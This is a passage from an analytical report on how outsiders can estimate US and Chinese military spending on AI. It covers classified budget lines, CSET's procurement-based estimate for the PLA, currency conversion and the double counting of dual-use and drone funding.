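Many other items have a published price and some classified details. Items with notes referring readers to "a higher classification" account for about $87 billion, a quarter of the mandatory request. The largest are Drone Dominance, Golden Dome and a network of satellites for tracking aircraft. The public knows the general purpose of most of these items and the planned quantities for some. But an outsider cannot work out, for example, how much of the satellite money is for software that picks out aircraft in radar data.

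Military equipment is sometimes public even when its use is secret. The AI Arsenal's data centres would meet the security standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence, so Congress could publish their cost while the Pentagon concealed which models they ran.

Programmes can also disappear from the public accounts when they move between agencies. In 2023 the Pentagon moved much of Project Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which does not publish its budget. An analyst who followed Maven's public funding could have mistaken the transfer for a cut. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that another part of the effort, a command and intelligence platform called the Maven Smart System, is under the Pentagon's own AI office. The 2027 request has a public figure for that platform, grouped with the Joint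 Fires Network, but people outside the government cannot calculate Maven's total funding without the agency's figure.

The Pentagon has not published a classified AI total either. Its 2021 inventory excluded classified activities because, according to GAO, the budget documents for classified work, like those for operating money, had not been fully converted into a form the center's software could read. The center planned to fix this in a second phase, along with the missing funding totals. The official in charge warned GAO that the next version might still be incomplete.

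GAO recommended that the Pentagon plan how to finish the inventory. GAO's record shows that it later closed the recommendation as implemented because the Pentagon had given the White House budget office a high-level roadmap with estimated completion dates, so the closure doesn't mean the inventory was finished. Even a finished inventory might not help outsiders much, because the Pentagon could classify the results. It has already restricted information about how it made the first inventory. GAO wrote one report with the full method for officials and a shorter one for the public.

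The department's AI strategies do not provide the missing spending information either. GAO reviewed nine AI strategies and plans from across the department, including a secret one from the Navy. None fully described the resources and investments needed, and four did not describe them at all.

### Setting limits on the hidden amount

Outsiders can estimate a minimum and a maximum for classified AI spending. The minimum comes from public budget lines that are labelled as AI but have classified contents. In the 2027 request, this is the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence, assuming the name is accurate. But this money also depends on reconciliation, and if Congress does not provide it, the minimum drops to zero.

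The total size of the budgets in which AI could be hidden sets an upper limit on classified AI spending. The US government publishes one total a year for each of its two intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program covers the Central Intelligence Agency and the national work of other intelligence agencies, while the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. For fiscal 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported $76.5 billion for the national programme, and the Pentagon reported $29.8 billion for the military one. Classified AI in these two budgets therefore cannot have cost more than their combined total of $106.3 billion.

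It almost certainly cost far less, because the same money pays for satellites, listening stations and tens of thousands of salaries. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that AI's share of the secret budgets is similar to its share of a public one. Cornillie's count for fiscal 2020 gives two possible shares of the Pentagon's research request, about 5% for activities that matched his five AI terms and about 10% with the words for autonomy added.

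| Estimate | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Floor without reconciliation | No confirmed spending | $0 |
| Floor with reconciliation | AI-enabled deterrence, 2027 request | $2.4 billion |
| Lower guess | 5% of the 2024 intelligence budgets | $5.3 billion |
| Higher guess | 10% of the 2024 intelligence budgets | $10.6 billion |
| Ceiling for military intelligence | Whole Military Intelligence Program, 2024 | $29.8 billion |
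| Ceiling for all intelligence | Both intelligence budgets, 2024 | $106.3 billion |

The two guesses in the middle are not very reliable. Cornillie counted whole activities, so his figures overstate AI's share. He also looked only at research, where AI is likely to be more common than in a budget that also covers salaries and running costs. But the share may be higher now, because his data are from 2020, and higher in intelligence agencies, which have unusually good uses for AI because they collect more images and recordings than people can examine. The true share could be well below 5% or above 10%.

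The ceiling is also too broad for military AI, because some of the national programme pays for civilian intelligence, and incomplete, because the Pentagon has classified weapons programmes outside the intelligence budgets. Adding the $87 billion of mandatory items with classified details would raise it to about $193 billion, even before counting classified weapons programmes in the regular budget. That sum mixes figures from two fiscal years and combines money Congress has provided with money it may never provide.

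Adding the intelligence totals to the defence budget would also be wrong, because it would count some dollars twice. Congress funds much of the intelligence work through the defence appropriation, and the Senate Appropriations Committee describes its $1.1 trillion bill as covering both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

Better arithmetic would not narrow the range much, because neither limit closely tracks AI spending. An official can raise the floor by putting AI in the name of a secret programme, and a satellite that goes over budget raises the ceiling. An agency could double its spending on AI without changing either. Publishing a single AI total for each intelligence budget would solve most of the problem, but governments have obvious reasons not to give rivals that information, and the Chinese government reveals even less.

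If classified AI took up 5% of the intelligence budgets, it would cost about three times the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon openly requested for AI for 2024, while at 1% it would cost a little over half that $1.8 billion. That range is too wide for anyone outside the government to tell whether most US military AI spending is public or secret.

### The renaming of the Pentagon's AI office

Public information about the Pentagon's AI office has become scarcer since November 2026. On 13 November the department renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, following a September executive order that requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The new name did not mark a technical advance or the arrival of a superhuman system. Existing programmes and contracts were to continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence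 Office* (2026).

The office also redesigned its website and removed basic details about its priorities and structure. By late November the leadership page listed only the head of the office and his deputy, though earlier versions had listed more officials. Vincent found that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System or provide an updated organisation chart. An anonymous source told her that the programme's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

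Timing may partly explain the missing details. The office was still changing the site, and Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that reorganising was normal. He was more critical of the silence about Maven's leadership, because people who depend on the system need to know who is accountable for it. The missing details did not include a spending total, so the redesign has not made the budget figures less complete. But analysts use organisation charts to work out which office controls a programme and therefore where to look for its money. The charts are more important when the budget line has a general title like "Major Equipment, OSD".

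The new vocabulary could also distort keyword counts. The executive order applies to official reports, websites and job titles, though existing laws still refer to artificial intelligence. If the 2028 budget documents adopt the new term, a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some programmes it found in earlier years. An analyst who did not update the search terms would then report a fall in AI spending that came entirely from the change of name.

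## Estimating what China's military spends on AI

China publishes no figure for military AI, and its defence budget isn't detailed enough for an outsider to calculate one. Estimates for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have to start from indirect evidence, such as purchasing notices and unexplained money in the science budget. The most cited estimate, from 2021, is $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, but the contracts behind its lower end had a combined known value of only $49 million.

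### What the official budget contains

Each March, China's finance ministry gives the national legislature a budget report with a total for defence. The total for 2026 is 1.9096 trillion yuan, or $276.8 billion, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). China Daily reports 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025 and 1.67 trillion for 2024.

Analysts can search the thousands of activities described in a Pentagon budget request for terms such as "machine learning", but China publishes nothing comparable. The last detailed breakdown of its defence budget covers 2017, when equipment took 41%, according to *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study of PLA purchasing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The government does not publish how it divides equipment spending among ships, missiles and software.

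The official total is also incomplete. According to a 2020 Pentagon report quoted by Fedasiuk and colleagues, the published budget "omits several major categories of expenditures". Analysts usually add the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force), the coast guard and some military research. Research is probably the most important omission for AI, because militaries spend more on researching a technology than on buying it while it is still being developed.

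### Rival totals for the whole defence budget

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025. That is over a third more than the official budget for that year, which comes to about $247 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Because SIPRI also converts at market exchange rates, most of the difference must be spending outside the official budget.

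In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) estimated China's 2024 military spending at $471 billion, about twice the official $232 billion. They were responding to claims of $700 billion, which some American politicians and military leaders had repeated. In a follow-up article, *China's Defense Spending* (2024), they object that the $700 billion estimates add categories of spending for China without adding similar ones for the United States, and they criticise how those estimates convert yuan into dollars.

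There are two common ways to convert. A market exchange rate is the price of dollars in yuan. Purchasing power parity is the rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. For China's economy as a whole it is roughly 4 yuan to the dollar, while the market rate in AFP's figure is 6.9. The 2026 budget can therefore have several dollar values:

| Conversion | Calculation | Result |
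|---|---|---|
| Market rate | 1,909.6 billion yuan ÷ 6.9 | $277 billion |
| Market rate for equipment (41%), parity for the rest | 782.9 ÷ 6.9 + 1,126.7 ÷ 4 | $395 billion |
| Parity throughout | 1,909.6 ÷ 4 | $477 billion |

The third figure is 72% higher than the first, though the PLA has the same soldiers and equipment in both cases. Parity makes sense for wages because, as the Lowy Institute points out, the same money employs more people in China than in the United States. It is less suitable for advanced equipment. Fravel and colleagues note that trade barriers and the cost of entering a new field can make some technologies more expensive for China than for the United States, so the rate should match the type of spending.

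AI spending is difficult to convert into dollars because it buys both labor, which is cheaper in China, and imported chips, which are not. The average AI contract in *Harnessed Lightning* was worth 1.7 million yuan. If it paid for Chinese engineers, it bought work that would cost about $425,000 in the United States. If it paid for imported graphics processors, it bought at most $246,000 worth, and less if a reseller charged extra to get around export controls. Fedasiuk and colleagues found contracts for both software and US-designed chips. They also misread the parity rate in a note, where they say the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar. A parity of 4 yuan to the dollar means that a yuan buys about 1.7 times as much in China as the exchange rate suggests.

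Differences in method affect the dollar totals more than they affect China's size relative to the United States. Fravel and colleagues put Chinese spending at about 36% of comparable US spending in 2024. This implies a US total of about $1.3 trillion, which is so high because they count more categories for both countries. SIPRI's figures put China at about 31% of the US level in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The dollar amounts mean little without the method behind them. For example, Nishanth P and Sankar report in *China announces defence budget increase of 7%* that the defence publisher Janes expects total Chinese defence spending to reach nearly $418 billion by 2030, which is less than Fravel and colleagues estimated for 2024.

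### How CSET reached $1.6 billion

None of these totals gives AI's share. To estimate it, Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Many described a need or invited bids, and 21,086 announced contract awards. Of these awards, 18,354 were public and the rest were confidential or secret. The public ones ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones.

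The researchers searched the names of the public awards for 14 terms, including the Chinese words for "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "prediction", and found 523 matches. They read these and removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as automatic drilling equipment. That left 343 contracts. They then assumed that equipment still took 41% of the defence budget and that AI's share of the equipment money equalled its share of the contracts:

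- AI's share of public awards: 343 ÷ 18,354 = 1.9%
- Equipment budget: 41% of $209 billion = $86 billion
- AI equipment: 1.9% of $86 billion = $1.6 billion

The calculation combines contracts from 2020, a budget from 2021 and an equipment share from 2017. These mismatches are small compared with the extrapolation from the observed contracts to the whole equipment budget. Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price. Those contracts averaged about $240,000 and totaled $49 million. (A note in the study gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, but 205 contracts at that average come to about 0.35 billion yuan, or $49 million.) If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, all 343 were worth about $82 million, or $123 million over a full year. The $1.6 billion estimate is 13 times that full-year figure.

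### What happens when an assumption changes

The estimate depends on AI being as common in the rest of the PLA's equipment spending as it is in public contracts. But public contracts may cover very little of that spending. If all 18,354 contracts had averaged $240,000, they would have been worth about $6.6 billion a year, or less than 8% of the $86 billion. The true share could be higher, since other contracts may be larger than AI contracts, but CSET published prices only for the AI ones.

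Fedasiuk and colleagues expect the most expensive AI projects to be classified, which would make their estimate too low. That is plausible, but the spending missing from their data also covers submarines, fighter aircraft and missiles, whose hulls, engines and explosives are not AI, so including it could instead lower AI's share. Nobody outside China knows which effect is larger. If a tenth of the 2,732 confidential and secret awards were for AI, AI's share of all awards would rise from 1.9% to 2.9%.

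AI's share of contracts can also differ greatly from its share of spending. Among AI contracts with known prices, the smallest was $1,300 for an alarm system and the largest was $3 million for a platform to manage drone data, yet each counted as one contract. Fedasiuk and colleagues call the AI contracts "noticeably small". The estimate would be $0.8 billion if they were worth half as much as the average contract for other goods, and $3.2 billion if they were worth twice as much. Outsiders can't check how the values compare, because CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* includes only the 343 AI contracts and not the roughly 18,000 others.

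The estimate depends even more on which buyers are counted. The PLA's five main service branches, including the Navy and the Air Force, awarded 3,726 of the public contracts, 5% of them for AI. State-owned defence companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded the other 14,628, about 1% of them for AI. It is doubtful whether a company's purchases belong in the calculation. When an aircraft maker buys a navigation module, the PLA pays for it later as part of the aircraft's price, so it is not a separate item in the PLA's equipment budget.

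The estimate also depends on which purchases count as AI-related. The researchers included ready-made drones, automatic weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution. Vehicles accounted for 121 of the 343 contracts, and the notices often did not specify whether a vehicle could navigate by itself or needed a remote pilot. A later CSET comparison of US and Chinese purchases counted only 119 Chinese military AI contracts. The table shows the results of the same formula when one assumption changes at a time.

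| Assumption changed | AI share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| Only 119 contracts count as AI | 0.6% | $0.6 billion |
| AI contracts worth half the average of others | 0.9% | $0.8 billion |
| Only buyers outside the service branches | 1.1% | $0.9 billion |
| No vehicles | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
| All 523 keyword matches count | 2.8% | $2.5 billion |
| A tenth of non-public awards are for AI | 2.9% | $2.5 billion |
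| Purchasing power parity instead of exchange rate | 1.9% | $2.8 billion |
| AI contracts worth twice the average of others | 3.7% | $3.2 billion |
| Only service branches | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |

The highest result is about seven times the lowest. Combining changes would widen the gap, although errors can also partly cancel out. For example, assuming that service branches have AI contracts of half the average value would give about $2.2 billion.

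Fedasiuk and colleagues describe $1.6 billion as a floor, because the calculation leaves out most research and they expect the most expensive projects to be secret. It is reasonable to think these omissions make the estimate too low, but $1.6 billion isn't a strict minimum, since four of the nine changes in the table produce a lower number. The records directly establish a minimum of only $49 million, from known contract prices over eight months, and even that depends on a broad definition of AI.

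### The missing research money

The upper end of the range, $2.7 billion, comes from another CSET study, which was earlier and used a different calculation. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. They started with the finance ministry's reported total for public science and technology spending, 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion).

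Acharya and Arnold used two large programmes to estimate how much civilian research involved AI. They searched grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of basic research, by keyword and found that 3.1% of the money went to AI. Using the foundation's own categories, they got 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% with automation added. For applied research and development, they examined 594 proposed projects in the National Key R&D Programs. Of these, 22 involved AI under a strict definition and 85 under a looser one that included robotics and "smart" systems.

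The military estimate was more speculative. The finance ministry had itemized 523.9 billion yuan of the science total, leaving 308.8 billion unexplained. Acharya and Arnold treated that remainder as the upper limit for the military portion. Following earlier scholars, they assumed that 60% of it paid for research and development, which gave about 185 billion yuan, or $27 billion. They had no evidence that the PLA devoted more or less of its research to AI than civilian agencies did, so they applied similar shares to this figure.

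| Type of research | Total budget | AI share | AI estimate | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion | Low to moderate |
| Civilian applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Military research and development | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| All public AI research | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

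Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that all of the unexplained money was military. If half of it was, the military estimate would fall to between about $0.13 billion and $1.3 billion. They asked readers to take only orders of magnitude from the results and not to cite the component figures on their own, because they had calculated those figures only as inputs to the total. Yet *Harnessed Lightning* used the top of the least certain component as one end of its range for PLA spending.

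The two ends of that range measure different things, so it has no clear meaning as a total. The $1.6 billion is an estimate of equipment purchases, and the $2.7 billion is a ceiling on research spending. If the equipment and research estimates are correct and don't overlap, total spending is between $1.9 billion and $4.3 billion, the sum of $1.6 billion for equipment and between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion for research. Some overlap is likely, since the equipment budget may also pay for research.

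The 2019 study is more useful for ruling out very large numbers. In 2018, the US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method or limit the figure to government research, but commentators compared it with the Pentagon's planned spending on AI research. Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence that China's public AI research cost a few billion dollars in 2018, and higher confidence that it did not cost tens of billions. Their conclusion is persuasive because $70 billion is more than the entire $63.3 billion that the finance ministry listed for basic research, applied research and development.

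Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, reviewed the CSET figures and concluded that even China's non-military AI research spending could not be credibly estimated. Military AI research spending is even harder to estimate, because both the military research budget and AI's share of it are unknown.

The caveats disappeared as other organisations repeated the figures. CCAS's *China-AI*, a summary by an Indian research centre, gives $2.7 billion as the estimate for military AI research and omits the much lower bottom of the range. It also gives civilian spending as between $90 million and $2 billion, apparently by combining the low estimate for basic research in dollars with the high estimate in yuan.

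### How a floor became parity

Many readers took *Harnessed Lightning* to mean that China was spending as much on military AI as the United States. The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* opens with the claim that the PLA appears to spend about the same as the US military. The subheading of the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* goes further and suggests that China may be spending more. (The newspaper also reversed another finding, reporting that only 22 of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were free of US restrictions, when the study had found that only about 22 faced them.)

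The comparison journalists repeat comes from CSET itself. The summary on its website calls PLA investment "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", and a member of the research team repeated the claim in an opinion article, *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*. The full study is more careful, claiming parity only if the PLA spends between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion, and cautioning that the two countries define AI and report spending differently.

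Fedasiuk and colleagues used analyses that put Pentagon spending in 2020 at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Over a third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, so China's $1.6 billion equipment estimate is better compared with the US total for both categories, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, than with the US figure for AI alone, which it exceeds. It is between a third and two-thirds of the combined US total. Removing the vehicles from the Chinese count gives $1.0 billion, which falls inside the US range for AI alone, so the claim of parity holds up better for the narrower category.

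The US and Chinese figures come from different methods: the US analyses covered research as well as procurement, while the $1.6 billion for China depends on equipment contracts. The comparison also depends on which US estimate is used. Cornillie's more generous keyword count for fiscal 2020 came to $7.9 billion with autonomy included, which would put China's $1.6 billion at about a fifth of the US level.

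MIT Technology Review concluded from CSET's earlier estimate, made in 2019, that the United States could be outspending China on defence AI. China's military spending may have changed between 2018 and 2020, but comparing the two studies cannot show whether it did, because one estimated spending on research and the other spending on equipment. This difference explains at least part of the shift from a possible American lead to parity.

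### No newer total and fewer sources

Nobody appears to have published a more recent total for PLA spending on AI, but CSET has continued to study Chinese purchasing. Its dataset of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, described by Army Recognition, shows who supplies the PLA. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), also from CSET, reviews thousands of requests for proposals from the same years to examine what the PLA wants to buy.

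Applying the 2021 formula to the 2026 budget gives about $2.1 billion, but that is not evidence of what the PLA now spends on AI. The increase of roughly $0.5 billion comes entirely from a larger defence budget and a different exchange rate, so the result would be the same whether the PLA had stopped buying AI in 2020 or greatly expanded its use since then. Comparing this figure with the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for 2027, which is mostly for computing infrastructure, would be even more misleading.

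Foreign researchers have also lost access to some Chinese data. In 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to collections including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a financial data company, restricted what overseas customers could see about Chinese businesses. Analysts use such records to find out who owns a supplier and whether it does military work, so the restrictions make even public contracts harder to interpret.

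Datasets for 2023 and 2024 show that procurement notices are still available, but the notices are difficult to verify. The PLA had blanked out parts of some notices in the 2020 collection before CSET obtained them, and CSET then removed text that would have revealed its source. That may have helped protect CSET's access, but other researchers cannot use the released files to find the original notices or to collect the same kind of sample for a later year. If a new count found fewer AI contracts, researchers would have to work out whether the PLA had bought less AI or published fewer of its purchases.

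## How dual-use money is counted twice

Because little is known about the PLA's own budget, analysts may look instead at the Chinese state's overall investment in technology, where the sums are far larger. Much of that money is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Analysts can easily count it more than once, because it often passes through several organisations that each report it. They can also count it as military when most of it pays for civilian work. Both errors affect American figures too.

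### How one sum becomes several

The simplest double count comes from adding a funder's records to a recipient's. If a defence ministry gives a university $10 million for research on image recognition, the ministry reports $10 million in grants and the university reports $10 million in income. An analyst who combines a list of grants with a survey of laboratories gets $20 million. Subcontracting has the same effect. When a ministry pays a contractor $100 million and the contractor pays $40 million of it to a software company, the two companies' sales add up to $140 million.

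Investments are harder to count correctly. Suppose a state fund invests $50 million in a start-up, which spends it all on navigation software for drones and then sells the software to the army for $60 million. Most of the $60 million covers the cost of development. Adding the investment to the sales gives $110 million, more than twice what the work cost.

A fund can also invest the same money repeatedly. The Pentagon wants $1.0 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in dual-use technologies, including AI hardware. The Pentagon plans to request no further money from Congress, because the fund would finance itself from returns and asset sales. If the fund invested the full $1.0 billion, sold those investments for $1.2 billion and reinvested the proceeds, its total investments would reach $2.2 billion, though Congress had provided only $1.0 billion.

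A military total can include civilian money if it counts everything a company raises. A company that earns 5% of its revenue from armed forces might raise $200 million to build hospital software, and a total for "investment in military AI companies" would include all $200 million. This error is especially likely for China because of military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian companies, universities and funds serve military needs, and making military institutions serve civilian ones. A link to the Chinese military may be a good reason to investigate a company, but it does not show how much of the company's money pays for military work.

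### Following the money through a Chinese guidance fund

Guidance funds are state-backed investment funds that support industries such as AI and semiconductors. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) explains that a government agency sets a fundraising target, contributes part of the money and usually seeks 70–80% from outside investors. Many of these investors are state-owned companies and banks, although the Chinese term for their money, "social capital", sounds private. In the first phase of the national semiconductor fund, the finance ministry held about 26%, the state tobacco company about 14%, and no private capital took part. An analyst who added state companies' technology investments to the guidance funds' capital would count the tobacco company's share twice.

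The announced size of a fund is usually its target. In early 2020, China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion), but they had raised only 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43%. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) found that 26% of 1,849 funds had reached their targets by 2021, though some of the others may have come close. Only 34% of the funds had made any investments. The semiconductor fund was an exception, raising 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase against a target of 120 billion.

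Wei and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to local politicians, who announce large targets to show enthusiasm for national priorities and then move to another post within a few years. In 2016 the city of Guiyang co-founded a big-data fund that was supposed to attract 100–150 billion yuan. The provincial leader behind the strategy left in 2017, and the researchers found no investments by the fund as of 2021. Even a fund for AI may invest in something else. A Chinese research firm cited by Luong and colleagues reported that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, and that some managers chose projects that barely qualified.

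These findings are several years old. The *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) prescribe remedies for problems such as incompetent or overly cautious fund managers, so the funds may now raise and invest more of what they announce.

Targets also cover many years, so they are a poor match for annual spending. Wei and colleagues compare the funds' combined target of $1.52 trillion with the $157.8 billion that the US government spent on research and development in 2021. If the funds raised 43% of the target and spread it over ten years, they would have about $66 billion a year, less than half the American figure.

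In 2015 the central government set up a fund for emerging industries, with a target of 40 billion yuan to invest through sub-funds. One of the main sub-funds raised about 18 billion yuan from the finance ministry, a state bank and others, and put 4.5 billion yuan into a further layer of funds. Adding the three figures to get 62.5 billion yuan would count some money more than once, because the 4.5 billion came out of the 18 billion, and some of the 18 billion presumably came out of the 40 billion.

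The funded companies include a cancer-drug developer, a cybersecurity company and a chip designer that works on AI. Wei and colleagues do not give the shares for AI or military use, so the last two rows of this table use assumptions.

| Stage | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| National fund's target | 40 billion yuan | Announced |
| Raised by one main sub-fund | 18 billion yuan | Reported |
| Invested in further funds | 4.5 billion yuan | Reported |
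| Reaches AI companies | 0.9 billion yuan | Assumes 20% |
| Pays for AI with a military use | 0.09 billion yuan | Assumes 10% |

The result is 90 million yuan, or about $13 million. The sub-fund raised 200 times as much. With a military share of 50%, the result would be 450 million yuan, still a fortieth of what the sub-fund raised. The true figure could be several times higher, since the sub-fund also invested directly in companies and the national fund had other sub-funds.

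China launched a much larger fund of this kind in December 2025, and Global Trade Alert's *China* lists AI and quantum technology among the fields it is meant to support. According to Caixin Global (2025), the central government put in 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) and hoped to mobilise 1 trillion. Reports soon gave the larger number as the fund's size. Zhu's (2025) headline is *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, and Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) gives an "estimated total scale" of 1 trillion yuan.

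The national fund has three regional funds below it. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) gives their registered contributions, which add up to about 122 billion yuan. Much of this is probably the central government's 100 billion, so adding the two figures would count that money twice. The regional funds then invest in smaller sub-funds, in which they cannot be the largest investor, according to China Daily (2025). Other investors would have to supply about 88% of the money for those sub-funds to reach 1 trillion yuan.

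Private money that enters a company after state money probably should not count as state spending. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that private venture funds tend to follow government funds into companies. Some of those private investors might have invested anyway.

The Pentagon's lending programme has a similar gap between public money and headline size. The 2027 request includes $20.0 billion for the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in industries that matter for defence. That money would cover the loans' expected cost to the government, while the law allows the office to lend up to $200 billion. Borrowers have to repay the loans, so the $200 billion is not spending in the usual sense, and adding it to the $20 billion would be wrong.

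### The $75 billion for drones

Overlapping categories can cause double counting within a single budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the total for drones and counter-drone technology included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon's budget also lists $20.6 billion for defences against drones. These two figures add up to $75.2 billion, so the reported total appears to be their sum.

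That would have counted some money twice, because nearly all of the group's money is for Drone Dominance, and the programme's $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems is also part of the $20.6 billion. Removing the overlap would leave $60.8 billion.

But the budget documents support a total of about $75 billion. The $60.8 billion figure leaves out about $14 billion for other drone programmes. The Department of War's overview book provides enough detail to divide the request without any overlap:

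| Purpose | Drone Dominance | Other programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $39.2 billion | $14.8 billion | $54.0 billion |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $20.6 billion |
| Total | $53.6 billion | $21.0 billion | $74.6 billion |

The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, used the figures in the bottom row when he presented the budget. He requested $53.6 billion "along with" $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the MQ-25, according to the Department of War transcript *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) rounded the total to "more than $70 billion".

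The table's total can be split into two similar pairs, either $53.6 billion and $21.0 billion or $54.0 billion and $20.6 billion, and the Pentagon seems to have mixed them up. The briefing slides, the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), list $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems". A later chapter of the overview book repeats this pairing. If the $20.6 billion is really the counter-drone total, adding it to Drone Dominance counts $14.4 billion twice and omits the $14.8 billion for other drones. The two errors almost cancel out, so the slides' total of "over $74B" is still nearly right.

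Readers of the press coverage could make a much larger error. MeriTalk lists the $53.6 billion, the $54 billion and the $20.6 billion one after another. Adding them gives $128.2 billion, which counts all of Drone Dominance twice.

A short note on the overlap can prevent double counting. The overview book lists $48.8 billion for critical minerals and $72.3 billion for two industrial programmes, and states that $30.8 billion belongs to both, so the combined total is $90.3 billion. There is no such note for AI and drones. The $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 includes $6.8 billion for building AI into platforms and other systems, and some of those platforms could be drones already counted in the $54.0 billion drone total. The combined total is therefore between $105.7 billion, if all of the $6.8 billion is counted twice, and $112.5 billion, if none of it is.

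### The global market for military AI

Readers often cannot see what market-research figures include. Medill on the Hill, a Northwestern University news service, puts worldwide sales of military AI at about $9.3 billion for 2024, with a forecast of over $19 billion for 2030. It attributes the estimate only to "analysts" and does not specify whether the market includes drones, computing equipment or research in government laboratories.

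The market figure probably uses a broader definition of AI spending than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for 2024, and the most cited estimate for China is $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. If all three figures used the same definition, the rest of the world would have spent between $4.8 billion and $5.9 billion, more than the United States and China together, which is hard to believe. But the market figure must also be much narrower than a count of every programme that mentions AI, because it is less than half of Deltek's $20.9 billion for the 2025 US request alone.

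Researchers who estimate a market by adding up suppliers' sales have to subtract what the suppliers sell to each other, or they will count subcontracted work twice. A sales total would also leave out software that armed forces write for themselves. The $9.3 billion estimate could therefore be too high or too low, even by its own definition.

The forecast implies growth of about 13% a year. The Pentagon's 2027 request for AI infrastructure is more than twice the forecast for the whole world in 2030. Congress may not provide that money, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the forecast counts government computing centres on anything like the scale the Pentagon proposed.

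### Deciding how much is military

The argument that all AI investment is potentially military has no obvious limit. A model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service gives its staff access to commercial models, and the Chinese government can press civilian companies to help the PLA. But anyone who counts China's civilian technology funds as military for these reasons should also count American companies' spending on AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), major US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That is more than 230 times the Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2025, and much of it serves shoppers, office workers and advertisers.

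The opposing view is that money is military only if there is a military customer. CSET's count of PLA contracts mostly follows this view. The approach relies on records that outsiders can check, but it misses secret purchases, research that has no buyer yet, and the commercial research behind any model that a military licenses.

For a spending total, counting what military customers buy is a better starting point than counting everything with potential military use, because purchases can be observed. Potential use is more relevant to estimating what a country could draw on in a long war, which depends on its whole economy.

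Analysts still need a rule for dual-use money, and a defensible one is to count it at a single point in the chain and multiply it by a stated military share. The right point depends on the question. An analyst measuring the Chinese government's contribution to its new national fund should count only the 100 billion yuan. An estimate of how much development the money pays for should include only what companies and laboratories receive, not transfers between funds or later sales of the products.

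The share is harder to establish. One option is to use the percentage of a company's revenue that comes from armed forces. For the company with 5% military revenue that raises $200 million, this gives $10 million. But the correct amount could be anywhere from zero, if the money is all for hospital software, to $200 million, if it is all for targeting software. Evidence about the project is therefore better than a company average. Without such evidence, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single number.

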